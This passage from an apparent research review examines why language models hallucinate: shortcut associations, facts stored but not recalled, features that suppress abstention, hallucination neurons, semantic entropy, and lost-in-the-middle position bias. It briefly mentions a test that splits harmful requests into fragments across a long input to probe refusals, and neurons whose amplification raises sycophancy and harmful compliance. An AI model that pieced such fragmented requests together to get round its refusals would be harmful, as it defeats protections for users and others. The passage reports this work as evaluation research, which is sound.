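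$$\frac{P(y_s \mid z)}{P(y^* \mid z)} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\pi_s}{\pi^*} \cdot \frac{r_s}{r^*} \;\gtrsim\; 1$$

The left side is the odds of the shortcut answer against the correct one. On the right, the first fraction compares how common the two pairs were in training, and the second compares how reliably each pair leads to its own answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pairing of short distances with walking is nine times as common as the pairing of car washes with bringing a car. If both pairs lead equally reliably to their answers, the model outputs "walk" about nine times as often as "drive".

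In the car-wash case, the model follows the wrong key. Hu and colleagues also describe a case where the model has the right key but retrieves the wrong relation. In their example, a prompt describes a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as possible answers. The description rules out Einstein, but training text links him to special relativity so often, and so rarely in the negative, that the model may answer "Einstein" as if the "not" were missing.

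### What the theorem assumes

By Bayes' rule, the odds between two keys after the prompt are the odds before it, multiplied by a factor for the evidence in the prompt:

$$\frac{P(k_s \mid z)}{P(k^* \mid z)} = \frac{\pi(k_s)}{\pi(k^*)} \cdot \frac{P(z \mid k_s)}{P(z \mid k^*)}$$

Hu and colleagues assume that the last fraction is 1, which means that once the prompt has presented the two candidates, nothing else in it shifts the balance between them. They assume the same for tasks, and they define the shortcut as the pair that was more frequent in training. Given these assumptions, it is unsurprising that the more frequent pair comes out as more probable. The theorem assumes, rather than explains, that a description ruling out Einstein does not count against him. The proof also drops a ratio of normalising constants on the grounds that it is bounded. This is harmless when the difference in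 frequency is large, but it could reverse the result when the difference is small.

Hu and colleagues say that the assumption fits cases where the two keys rarely appeared together in training. If they often did, the model may have learned which one matters and may not follow the shortcut. They also prove a version with a looser assumption, in which the prompt can raise or lower the weight of each pair by a factor of up to $B$. The model still follows the shortcut if it was more than $B^2$ times as common in training, provided each pair still leads mainly to its own answer. For $B = 3$, that means more than nine times as common.

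Li and colleagues measured something close to the missing evidence factor. For seven open models, they varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded the log-odds of "walk" against "drive" at each distance. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short distance is sensible. In all seven models, the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee-shop curve, but was shifted towards driving by between 2.0 and 10.1 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of driving by roughly 7 to 24,000. If the need to bring the car had decided the answer, the models would have given driving the higher odds at every distance.

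So the assumption fails for these models, because the prompt does shift the balance, sometimes by a large amount. In six of the seven, the shift was too small at short distances, and the models switched to "drive" only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly said "drive" because its preference for walking was weak. Its log-odds favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away by only 0.9, so a shift of 2.5 reversed the preference. These results fit the looser theorem, in which associations and evidence compete, but they do not show that the associations come from frequency in the training text.

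The surrounding instructions can matter just as much. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car-wash question at 100 metres. With a short instruction to reason in a structured way, the model passed all 100 trials. When the same instruction was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind used in products, it passed 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. The weights were the same throughout, so the model did not lack the knowledge. However, the tests covered only one question, so they provide little evidence of how common such swings are.

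### Questions about scientists

Hu and colleagues built a test called TrapQA to see whether models fail on facts they can state in isolation. To make its larger part, Scientist QA, they removed the names from the profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, measured how similar the profiles were, and kept the most similar 0.01% of pairs. Google's Gemini then wrote a description that fits both members of a pair, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. For example, one question asks whether Edward Witten or Albert Einstein is the theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

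After filtering, 2,925 questions remained. The researchers asked the models about the decisive fact in two separate conversations, one for each candidate. In this example, they asked whether Einstein received the prize and, separately, whether Witten did. None of the models could search the web. If a model answers both questions correctly and still picks Einstein, it had the relevant facts.

The table gives the error rates with little and much reasoning before the answer (for DeepSeek, with its reasoning mode off and on). The middle column gives the share of wrong choices for which the model had answered both probes correctly. The last column covers a separate set of 500 everyday questions.

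| Model | Scientist errors, low / high reasoning | Errors with both facts known, low / high | Everyday errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.50% / 3.15% | 78% / 80% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.76% / 10.26% | 58% / 53% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.90% / 6.22% | 61% / 36% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.23% / 10.56% | 55% / 45% | 36.4% |

Gemini helped to write the scientist questions, so its low error rate may be partly an artefact.

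Claude with low reasoning answered both probes correctly for 2,233 questions and still chose the wrong scientist in 424 of them. Luck on the probes explains little of this. A model that knew nothing, but gave different answers to the two probes, would get them backwards as often as right, and Claude got them backwards only 25 times. Claude's error rate was 19% when it knew both facts and 40% when it did not, so ignorance matters, but many of its errors were not due to a missing fact.

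It is less clear that shortcut associations caused these errors. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the highest error rate fell to 3.38%, and six of the eight settings had no errors. An association strong enough to override the prompt should have caused at least some errors in those six settings too. More reasoning also helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal. A model that has to reply with just a name can do little computation to recall two facts and compare them, which may explain some of the errors.

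The results on fame are also hard to explain with a theory based on frequency. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, judging by the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia pages, yet every model made fewer errors on those questions. Claude with low reasoning was wrong on 17.4% of them, against 34.2% of the rest. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular award, university or role, rather than a preference for famous names. That may be right, but they did not measure how often such links occur in the training text, which the developers keep private.

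A simpler explanation is that models recall facts about famous people more easily, so they can more easily rule out a famous wrong candidate. Other results from the same test support this. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning chose wrongly 46% of the time when it missed only the fact that rules out the wrong candidate, compared with 32% when it missed only the fact about the right candidate.

All eight settings missed the same ten questions, many more than independent errors would produce. In one of these questions, the right answer was Jennifer Doudna and the wrong one was Frances Arnold. Hu and colleagues interpret the overlap as a sign of a shared shortcut, but shared gaps in knowledge or a few mistakes in the answer key could also explain it.

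### Everyday questions

The 500 everyday questions are better evidence that models fail to use information they have, because the prompt contains the decisive information. The researchers used a database of the first words that people associate with a given word to write situations in which the obvious association leads to the wrong choice. In one, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brake battery, and the options are to tow the trailer there or to walk over without it. At least one of the four models failed on 211 of the 500 questions.

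However, a correct answer to such a question is harder to interpret than a wrong one. Li and colleagues point out that a model might say "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it has learned that driving is the safer recommendation. To distinguish these reasons, they wrote 100 scenarios in pairs that differ by a small edit. For instance, replacing "couch" with "lamp" removes the reason to take the more laborious option. All ten models they tested still chose that option in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a constraint that applied, but it acted on an absent one in 18% of trials.

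Models therefore also make the opposite error to the one Hu and colleagues describe. Car-wash errors seem to be concentrated in prompts where an object has to be present at the destination. On a broader set of prompts, 14 models averaged 61.5% for this kind of hidden constraint, but between 82% and 93% for other kinds, such as a tool that cannot do the job.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

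Research suggests that a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when needed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens. They asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To find out whether a model has stored a fact, they give it the passage that leads up to the fact and cut it off just before the answer. The model either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. To find out whether it can recall the fact, they ask four questions without the passage. Two ask for the second item in the fact and two ask in reverse, for the first. If $g(q)$ is the share of eight attempts at question $q$ that are correct, leaving out those that cannot be graded, then

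$$\text{stored: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one of 2 questions}, \qquad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for all 4 questions}$$

By this measure, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not recall 25–33% of them.

The standard for knowing a fact is much stricter than the standard for having stored it, and this accounts for an unknown part of the gap. Suppose a model found every kind of question equally hard and had an independent 90% chance of passing each one. It would count as having stored 99% of the facts but as knowing only 66%. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the next, so the true distortion should be smaller.

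Other results from the study do not depend on this comparison. When the models reasoned before answering the same four questions, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. They also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but not when the questions were multiple choice, so they could often recognise an answer they could not produce.

Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern for obscure facts. The share of facts that frontier models had stored was only a few percentage points lower for obscure facts than for popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. This challenges the common view that models get obscure facts wrong because they never learned them. But even an obscure fact on Wikipedia is better documented than most facts about private people. The 95–98% figure does not apply to facts that appear only once in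 the training text, or not at all, which the singleton rate concerns.

### How a familiar name suppresses "I can't answer"

A model that cannot recall an answer could still say so. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they affect each other. Their example is a question about which sport someone plays.

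1. The format of a conversation with a user activates "can't answer" features. These push the model towards saying that it lacks the information, so declining is the default.
2. If the question is about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, "unknown name" features strengthen that default, and the model declines.
3. If it is about Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active instead and inhibit the "can't answer" features.
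4. With the default suppressed, the features linking Jordan to basketball determine the answer.

To test this, the researchers directly activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and the model quite consistently replied that he plays chess.

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the information to answer. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. The "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly, the model eventually declined to answer. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention.

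Unlike in the car-wash error, the model here may not have the right answer. The information it fails to use is a sign that it lacks the answer. This mechanism therefore complements the explanation that models guess because training rewards it. Post-training did teach this model to abstain, but whether it abstained depended partly on whether a name was familiar.

The evidence comes from a handful of prompts to one model, and the interventions often had to be far stronger than the model's normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

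*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a test of many models on named people and other entities, and the results fit the general picture. Models often answered "unknown" for groups of names they rarely recognised, and almost never for names every model recognised. But some models never declined and wrote a confident biography for every name, sometimes of the wrong person, so evidently not all language models decline by default.

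### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Other researchers have looked for individual neurons, the units of the small neural network in each layer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked six open models trivia questions ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without ever saying "I don't know". For each neuron $j$, they measured its share of the layer's output at the words that contain the answer:

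$$\text{contribution}_j = \frac{\lVert h^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $h$ is the output of the layer's small network and $h^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether an answer was false. The training penalised every neuron that the classifier used, so it kept only a few. Those that pointed towards a false answer are the "H-Neurons", typically fewer than one in a thousand.

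On new trivia questions, the classifier identified hallucinations with 70–84% accuracy, compared with 56–68% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine, its accuracy was 72–97% in five of the six models. In the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy was 43%, lower than that of the random neurons.

When Gao and colleagues then amplified the neurons, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise (such as a question about cats' feathers), to follow misleading text in the prompt, to abandon a correct answer when the user objected, and to comply with harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the neurons reflect "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth. The classifiers also worked on the base models, before post-training, which suggests that the pattern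 arises in pretraining.

These neurons are little evidence of whether a model had the right answer. A model can't have knowledge of an invented medicine, yet the classifier usually detected hallucinations about those too. The neurons seem to track a model's tendency to answer whether or not it knows the answer, so they fit the guessing explanation at least as well as this one.

Hallucination neurons are also less distinctive than their name suggests. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in two of Google's small Gemma models and confirmed that a few neurons can predict hallucinations. But of the 22 neurons they selected in one model across three sets of questions, 19 were highly correlated with neurons that were not selected. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, they often got different neurons, and no neuron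 was selected for all three sets.

Switching off the selected neurons did not improve accuracy, which fell from 49.6% to 47.2% on trivia in one model and from 48.6% to 47.7% on biomedical questions in the other. Cavus and colleagues count a refusal as incorrect, so the drops could reflect more refusals, more false answers or both. Finding neurons that predict hallucinations has not yet provided a simple way to prevent them.

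### Measuring disagreement between answers

Semantic entropy tries to detect hallucinations from the outside, without access to a model's internal activity. The idea is to ask the same question several times and see how much the answers differ in meaning. Software groups together the answers that imply each other, and then computes

$$H = -\sum_{C} p(C) \ln p(C)$$

where $p(C)$ is the share of answers in group $C$.

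Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a certain ferry was built. Five answers amount to Bergen, three to Gdańsk and two to Turku. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 1.03$$

which suggests that the model is guessing. If all ten answers meant Bergen, the entropy would be 0, even if every answer were worded differently. A measure that treated each wording as a separate answer would give the maximum for ten answers, 2.30, and raise a false alarm.

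But the entropy would also be 0 if the model said Bergen ten times when the ferry had come from Gdańsk. Semantic entropy measures agreement, so it misses errors that a model makes consistently. A strong shortcut association should produce this kind of error.

Hu and colleagues tested this on Scientist QA with Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored 0.528, and 0.518 on the questions where the model had both facts. This is a hard test for semantic entropy because the samples can't differ much when there are only two possible answers. Detectors that used the model's internal activity scored somewhat better, from 0.57 to 0.66. A fact-checking program that compared the answer with both scientists' profiles scored 0.987, but it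 had information that the other detectors lacked.

Kim and colleagues found a similar weakness in seven detectors based on uncertainty, some of which compare repeated answers, though they did not test semantic entropy itself. The detectors gave their highest scores to replies in which the model had already expressed doubt, which are the replies that least need a detector. When the models could say "I don't know", the detectors missed 31% of the expressions of doubt, 36% of the errors that rewording could correct, and 50% of the confident errors that persisted through every rewording. Results varied widely between detectors, and those that used internal activity were best at finding persistent errors. This is a reason to keep working on internal detection, even though nobody has found a unique set of hallucination neurons.

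### Telling missing knowledge from misused knowledge

The rewording experiment by Kim and colleagues also gives an estimate of how many errors models make despite having the right knowledge. For 62% of the wrongly answered questions, at least one rewording, instruction or sampling setting produced the right answer. Since none of these variations added information, this suggests that most of the errors were not due to missing knowledge. But the estimate may be too high, because a single right answer was enough for a question to count. For a typical question in this group, the models were right in only about 13–17% of the variations, and some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses.

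The distinction does help predict which remedies work. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the errors they detected when some rewording could produce the right answer, but only about 4% when none could. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of the persistent errors.

Still, a model may already have the facts even when supplying them corrects its error. In Scientist QA, supplying profiles eliminated nearly all the errors, including many where the model had answered both probes correctly. A model may also have a fact that it fails to produce, because an untried wording might succeed. Tests of behaviour therefore cannot prove that a model lacks a piece of knowledge, though they can show that it has it.

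A cleaner test would use training text that the researchers control, as Miao and Kearns did for the singleton rate. The researchers could make a competing association more common while keeping the number of times a fact appears constant. If errors rose, the association would be overriding a fact that appeared just as often in training. They could then keep the association constant and make the fact rarer, to see how many errors come from weak or missing knowledge. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on the commercial models in TrapQA because they don't control the models' training.

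## The view that information is lost inside long inputs

Position is easier to study than training text, because anyone can move a passage within a prompt and ask the same question again. The words stay the same, so any change in accuracy must come from the passage's position. These experiments are the main evidence that a model can fail to use the right passage in its context because of where it appears.

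A model that misses a passage hallucinates only if it answers anyway. Most of these experiments measure accuracy, so they show how often models fail to use the information, but only indirectly how often they make something up.

### Moving the answer through a list of documents

The effect takes its name from *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Liu, Lin and colleagues that appeared in a journal in 2024. Their experiment used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a Wikipedia paragraph answers. For each question, they built a list of 10, 20 or 30 short passages, only one of which contained the answer. The rest were distractors, which resemble the needed information but do not answer the question. The researchers searched Wikipedia for the passages most relevant to the question and left out any that contained a known answer.

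They then moved the answer passage to different places in the list. They also asked the questions with no passages, to see what the models could answer from memory, and with the answer passage alone. A response counted as correct if it contained a known answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages, which made a prompt of only about 3,000 tokens.

| Model | From memory | Answer in 1st passage | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Answer passage alone |
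|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |

In the best-known result, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by 22 points when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth, then partly recovered as the answer neared the end, forming a U-shaped curve. With the answer in the tenth passage, the model did slightly worse than with no passages. The models were instructed to use the search results, so GPT-3.5-Turbo may sometimes have declined to give an answer it would have given from memory, or a distractor may have led it to a wrong one. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

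The other models fit the famous curve less well. LongChat's accuracy fell by 16 points but hardly recovered when the answer was at the end. The accuracy of Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B varied by only four or five points with the position of the answer passage, and fell far more when the other 19 passages were added. MPT-30B answered 82% of the questions correctly when it had only the answer passage, but at most 56% when it had all 20. So even in 2023, only some models had a deep dip in the middle, and the position of the answer often mattered less than the presence of other passages.

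Liu and colleagues checked several other explanations. They shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random, in case the models expected the best search results to come first. This flattened the curve a little but did not remove the dip. Replacing the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, which are much easier to rule out, raised accuracy, but the dip remained. GPT-4 did better than the other models on a sample of 500 questions but still had a U-shaped curve. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a context window four times as large had almost exactly the same scores as the original at every position.

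### Looking up random identifiers

The researchers also designed a task that requires almost no understanding of language, unlike answering a question from a passage. The model receives a long list of pairs of random identifiers and has to return the identifier paired with a given one. In a shortened example, the list pairs "9f4ab37c" with "e03d18b2", so when given "9f4ab37c", the model should return "e03d18b2". The model can't answer from memory because the identifiers are new.

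The lists had 75, 140 or 300 pairs, up to about 15,000 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B struggled with the longer lists and did worst when the right pair was in the middle. With 300 pairs, the larger-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo copied the right string only 45.6% of the time at its worst position, even though the string was in its prompt. With 140 pairs, LongChat tended to write a program for looking up the value instead of giving the value when the right pair came first.

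### Three tests of the cause

The first test concerned the causal mask, which stops each token from using information from later ones. All the models in the table have this mask. Encoder–decoder models do not apply it to their input. Their encoder processes the whole prompt in both directions, and a separate decoder then writes the answer. Flan-UL2, one of these models, varied in performance by only 1.9 points between its best and worst positions on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the maximum length used in its training. On longer inputs, its performance also followed the U-shaped curve.

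The second test tried to give ordinary models part of the same advantage by putting the question both before and after the documents. When the question comes only at the end, the model processes every document without information about what to look for. The change nearly solved the problem on the identifier task, where the model that had fallen to 45.6% got every pair right. It made little difference on the document task, where accuracy rose slightly when the answer was in the first passage and fell slightly elsewhere.

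The third test was of instruction tuning, which might teach a model to give the start of an input more weight because training examples often put the instruction there. But MPT-30B had a U-shaped curve even before tuning. The gap between its best and worst positions was nearly 10 points before tuning and about 4 after. Among Meta's Llama 2 models, the smallest was biased towards only the end of the input, while the two larger ones were biased towards both ends, with or without tuning.

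Liu and colleagues called these investigations preliminary. None of the three identifies a single cause of the dip, but they do rule out instruction tuning as its only cause.

### Why "needle in a haystack" tests look solved

The needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, became the standard way to check a long context window. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text, asks a question that the sentence answers, and repeats this with the needle at different depths.

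Strong models now pass such tests at lengths far beyond those in the 2023 experiments. According to *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, a 2025 Google study, Gemini 2.5 Flash answers simple factual questions very accurately wherever the needle is, even when the input almost fills its window. *LEAPS* (2026) describes recall as "mostly saturated" for commercial models at 512,000 tokens, on tests that include a version of the key–value task. But the average score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 88% at 8,000 tokens to 53% at 128,000.

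These tests are easy in one important way because the question usually shares words with the needle. Attention is good at finding such matches, since the query from a word in the question can align closely with the key of the same word in the text, however much text separates them.

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, built a test without this help. In one example, the needle says that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The needle does not mention Dresden, so the model has to make the link from knowing that the opera house is there. In one comparison at 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 98.5% when the question repeated the needle's words, 56.2% when the model had to make one such link, and 25.9% when it had to make two. So although a perfect needle score is good evidence that a model can find matching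 words anywhere in its window, the model may still fail to use passages that don't share the question's words.

### Position and distractors in LongSeal

Harder questions give a better idea of what happens in practice. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions for which a web search returns conflicting, outdated or unhelpful pages. The hardest 111 are those that GPT-4.1 and several other models failed in every one of 10 to 15 attempts. GPT-5, which came out later, answered 43% of these correctly with search. On the wider set of 254 questions, DeepSeek-R1 got 22% right without search and only 11% when the researchers put search results in its prompt.

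LongSeal, part of SealQA, repeats the design of the 2023 document experiment with these 254 questions and full web pages. Each prompt contains one page that supports the right answer and 12, 20 or 30 pages that look relevant but do not help. The prompts average about 28,000, 55,000 and 70,000 tokens, respectively.

Pham and colleagues found no clear U-shaped curve. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy hardly depended on where the right page was, and Llama 4 Scout did slightly better when the page came later. More distractors lowered accuracy. With the right page first, GPT-4.1-mini dropped from 32.7% with 12 distractors to 29.5% with 30, and GPT-4o-mini dropped from 24.0% to 3.9%. The added pages also made the prompts longer, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of distraction from the effect of length.

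The researchers conclude that newer models are less prone to the effect and now have more general difficulty recognising the relevant page. The second claim is better supported than the first. The researchers tested only four models on LongSeal, all small or mid-sized, and some scored too low to show a dip. Llama 3.2 11B answered about 2% of the questions correctly with 30 distractors, roughly six out of 254, so its score could hardly be lower in the middle. GPT-4.1-mini scored high enough to show a deep dip, but with 254 questions and accuracy around 30%, a dip of three or four points would be hard to distinguish from noise. LongSeal also puts the question before the documents, whereas the main 2023 experiment put it after them, and this can change the curve.

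### How large the effect is now

By 2026, the dip on simple document questions had shrunk to a few points in the strongest models tested for it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document experiment in four languages, with 500 questions in each. They put the answer in the same five positions as the 2023 study and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. The table gives that gap in percentage points for four of the eight models they tested, all without extended reasoning.

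| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-5.2's gap in English is about a tenth of GPT-3.5-Turbo's in 2023. It is also close to what chance could produce. The gap between a best and a worst score can never be negative, so some gap appears even if position does not matter. Suppose that a sixth of the 500 questions, about 83, were toss-ups that the model got right half the time at any position. The expected gap between the best and worst of five positions would then be about

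$$2.33 \times \frac{\sqrt{83 \times 0.25}}{500} \approx 0.021$$

or 2.1 points. The square root is the typical random variation in the number of right answers, and 2.33 is the average range of five random scores in units of that variation.

However, chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues report that most of their models still did better when the answer was at the start or end than in the middle, and random variation would not repeatedly put the lowest score in the middle. The evidence favours a weaker dip over no dip, though the dip may be too small to matter for any one of the strong models in English.

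The experiment's distractors were also easier than the original's. They were random documents from the same dataset, while Liu and colleagues mostly used passages that a search engine had ranked as relevant. This difference may explain some of the improvement since 2023, although GPT-3.5-Turbo still had its dip with random distractors.

Extended reasoning flattened the curves further. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly at more positions with reasoning than without it. Without reasoning, the model failed to reconcile conflicting documents in about 38% of them and did not pick out the most relevant document in 28%. They could not identify a cause in the rest. Reasoning seems to help by making the model compare documents, but it takes more computation and slows the answers.

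Position can matter even when the input is short. In a separate test, Li and colleagues moved the correct answer to multiple-choice questions between A and D. When GPT-5.2 was asked to think step by step, its accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English but by 20.8 in Chinese, although its gap on the Chinese document task was only 2.7. A model that is barely affected by position on one task can therefore have a strong position bias on another.

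### Why the shape of the curve varies

The layout of the prompt strongly affects the result. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) tested small open models on the 10-document version of the original task, using 800 questions. A transformer with 2.8 billion weights was 5.2 points more accurate with the answer at the start than in the middle, and 7.5 points more accurate with it at the end. On a smaller sample, a different prompt template cut the advantage of the start from 7.0 points to 0.5.

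Behera and colleagues tested a model that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Placing the answer at the start gave no advantage until they put the question both before and after the documents, which created an advantage of 10.3 points. Putting the question only before the documents cut the advantage of placing the answer at the end from 7.0 points to 1.0. Liu and colleagues had also found that repeating the question helped most when the answer came first, though the change was slight in their transformers. These models are too small and too old to represent current products, but the results are a reason to distrust any position curve measured with a single prompt.

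The effect of position also depends on the task. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test of long-document comprehension, found the usual dip in the middle when models had to work with words or paragraphs. When they had to choose the sentence missing from a document, most did best in the middle. The researchers attribute this peak to shallow cues such as overlapping words, so it is not evidence that models understand the middle better. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful requests into fragments and placed them in different parts of a 16,000-token input. The safety of GPT-OSS-120B's responses depended little on where the fragments were, but safety is only an indirect measure of whether the model found them.

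Some recent models are still far less accurate when the task is in the middle of a long input and the surrounding text resembles it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of a long input and filled the rest with solved maths problems, unanswered maths problems or ordinary prose. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at 8,000 tokens for the four newest models. In the last column, the problem appears both in the middle and at the end.

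| Model | Solved problems: end / middle | Unanswered problems: end / middle | Unanswered problems: both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 / 98 | 100 / 68 | 96 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98 / 98 | 100 / 64 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 96 / 98 | 98 / 78 | 98 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 98 / 90 | 100 / 44 | 100 |

Each score is based on only 50 problems, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 100% to 44% is far too large to be noise. It is less certain what the fall measures, because the prompt is full of unanswered problems and the model has to work out which one to solve. A problem at the end is the natural candidate. In five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to a problem in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when the problem came last. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions may explain the result as well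 as position does.

The results with ordinary prose support that reading. When the problems were surrounded by solved problems at 64,000 tokens, the older MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of those at the end and 8% of those in the middle. When they were surrounded by prose, it did slightly better in the middle than at the end. Three of the five older models stayed within four points at every length with prose as filler. The clearest exception was the small Qwen 2.5 7B, which lost about 30 points in the middle at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. In larger models, a middle position seems to do most harm when nearby text competes with the right passage.

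The weakness can also shrink during training. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B, an open model, as it trained on long texts. At first, on inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model assigned a much lower probability to the right answer when the needle lay between 30% and 80% of the way through. With more training, that difference became substantially smaller.

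## Is the weakness in the middle built in or learned?

Training on long texts shrank the dip in Hunyuan-A13B, but that does not show what caused the dip. One explanation is that the transformer's causal mask and residual connections give the two ends of an input more influence than the middle before the model has learned anything. Another is that models learn to favour the ends because their training data rewards it. Developers can address a learned bias by varying where the useful information sits in training examples. If the bias is built into the architecture, they may have to redesign part of the transformer or train deliberately against a tendency that every new model starts with.

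### Why the causal mask favours the start

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that a deep stack of attention layers with a causal mask comes to favour the first token, regardless of the text's content. Their proof covers attention alone, without residual connections.

To see why, imagine a walk that starts at the last token in the top layer. At each layer, the walk moves to a token chosen at random, with probabilities equal to the attention shares. The causal mask lets it stay where it is or move back, but never forwards. Once it reaches the first token it cannot leave, because the first token can attend only to itself. Softmax never gives a permitted token a share of exactly zero, so with enough layers the walk almost certainly ends at the first token. The chance that it ends at a given token is that token's influence. For every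 token $j$ after the first,

$$P^{(t)}_{ij} \leq C\,\big(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\big)^t$$

Here $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ is the influence of token $j$ on token $i$ at depth $t$, $C$ is a constant below 1, and $\varepsilon$ is a lower limit on the share of attention any permitted token receives. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each layer lowers the ceiling on token 11's influence by 10% and the ceiling on token 51's by half. Restricting attention to a window of nearby tokens slows this collapse but does not stop it.

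Positional encodings pull the other way. One type, ALiBi, subtracts $m$ from the attention score for every token of distance, so nearby tokens get larger shares. A token $x$ places back then loses a factor of $e^{-mx}$. But a more distant token also has more routes to the end, because the walk can stop at more combinations of tokens in between. With $t+1$ layers, its influence is roughly proportional to

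$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}, \qquad \text{which peaks at } x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

With $m = 0.1$, the peak is about 95 tokens back in an 11-layer network and about 285 tokens back in a 31-layer one. The peak moves towards the start as layers are added and towards the end as the distance penalty gets stronger. Rotary encoding has the same trade-off, but its penalty is much weaker.

This formula has a single peak, so it does not produce a curve that is high at both ends and low in the middle. Real models also do not put all their weight on the first token, a mismatch that Wu and colleagues left as an open problem.

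### A U-shape before any training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, adds residual connections and starts from an untrained network. Random weights make the scores between queries and keys hover around zero, so softmax gives equal shares. The third token, for example, gives a third of its attention to itself and a third to each of the two before it. The residual connection meanwhile keeps part of each token's own vector. If attention contributes a share $\alpha$ in each layer, one layer does this:

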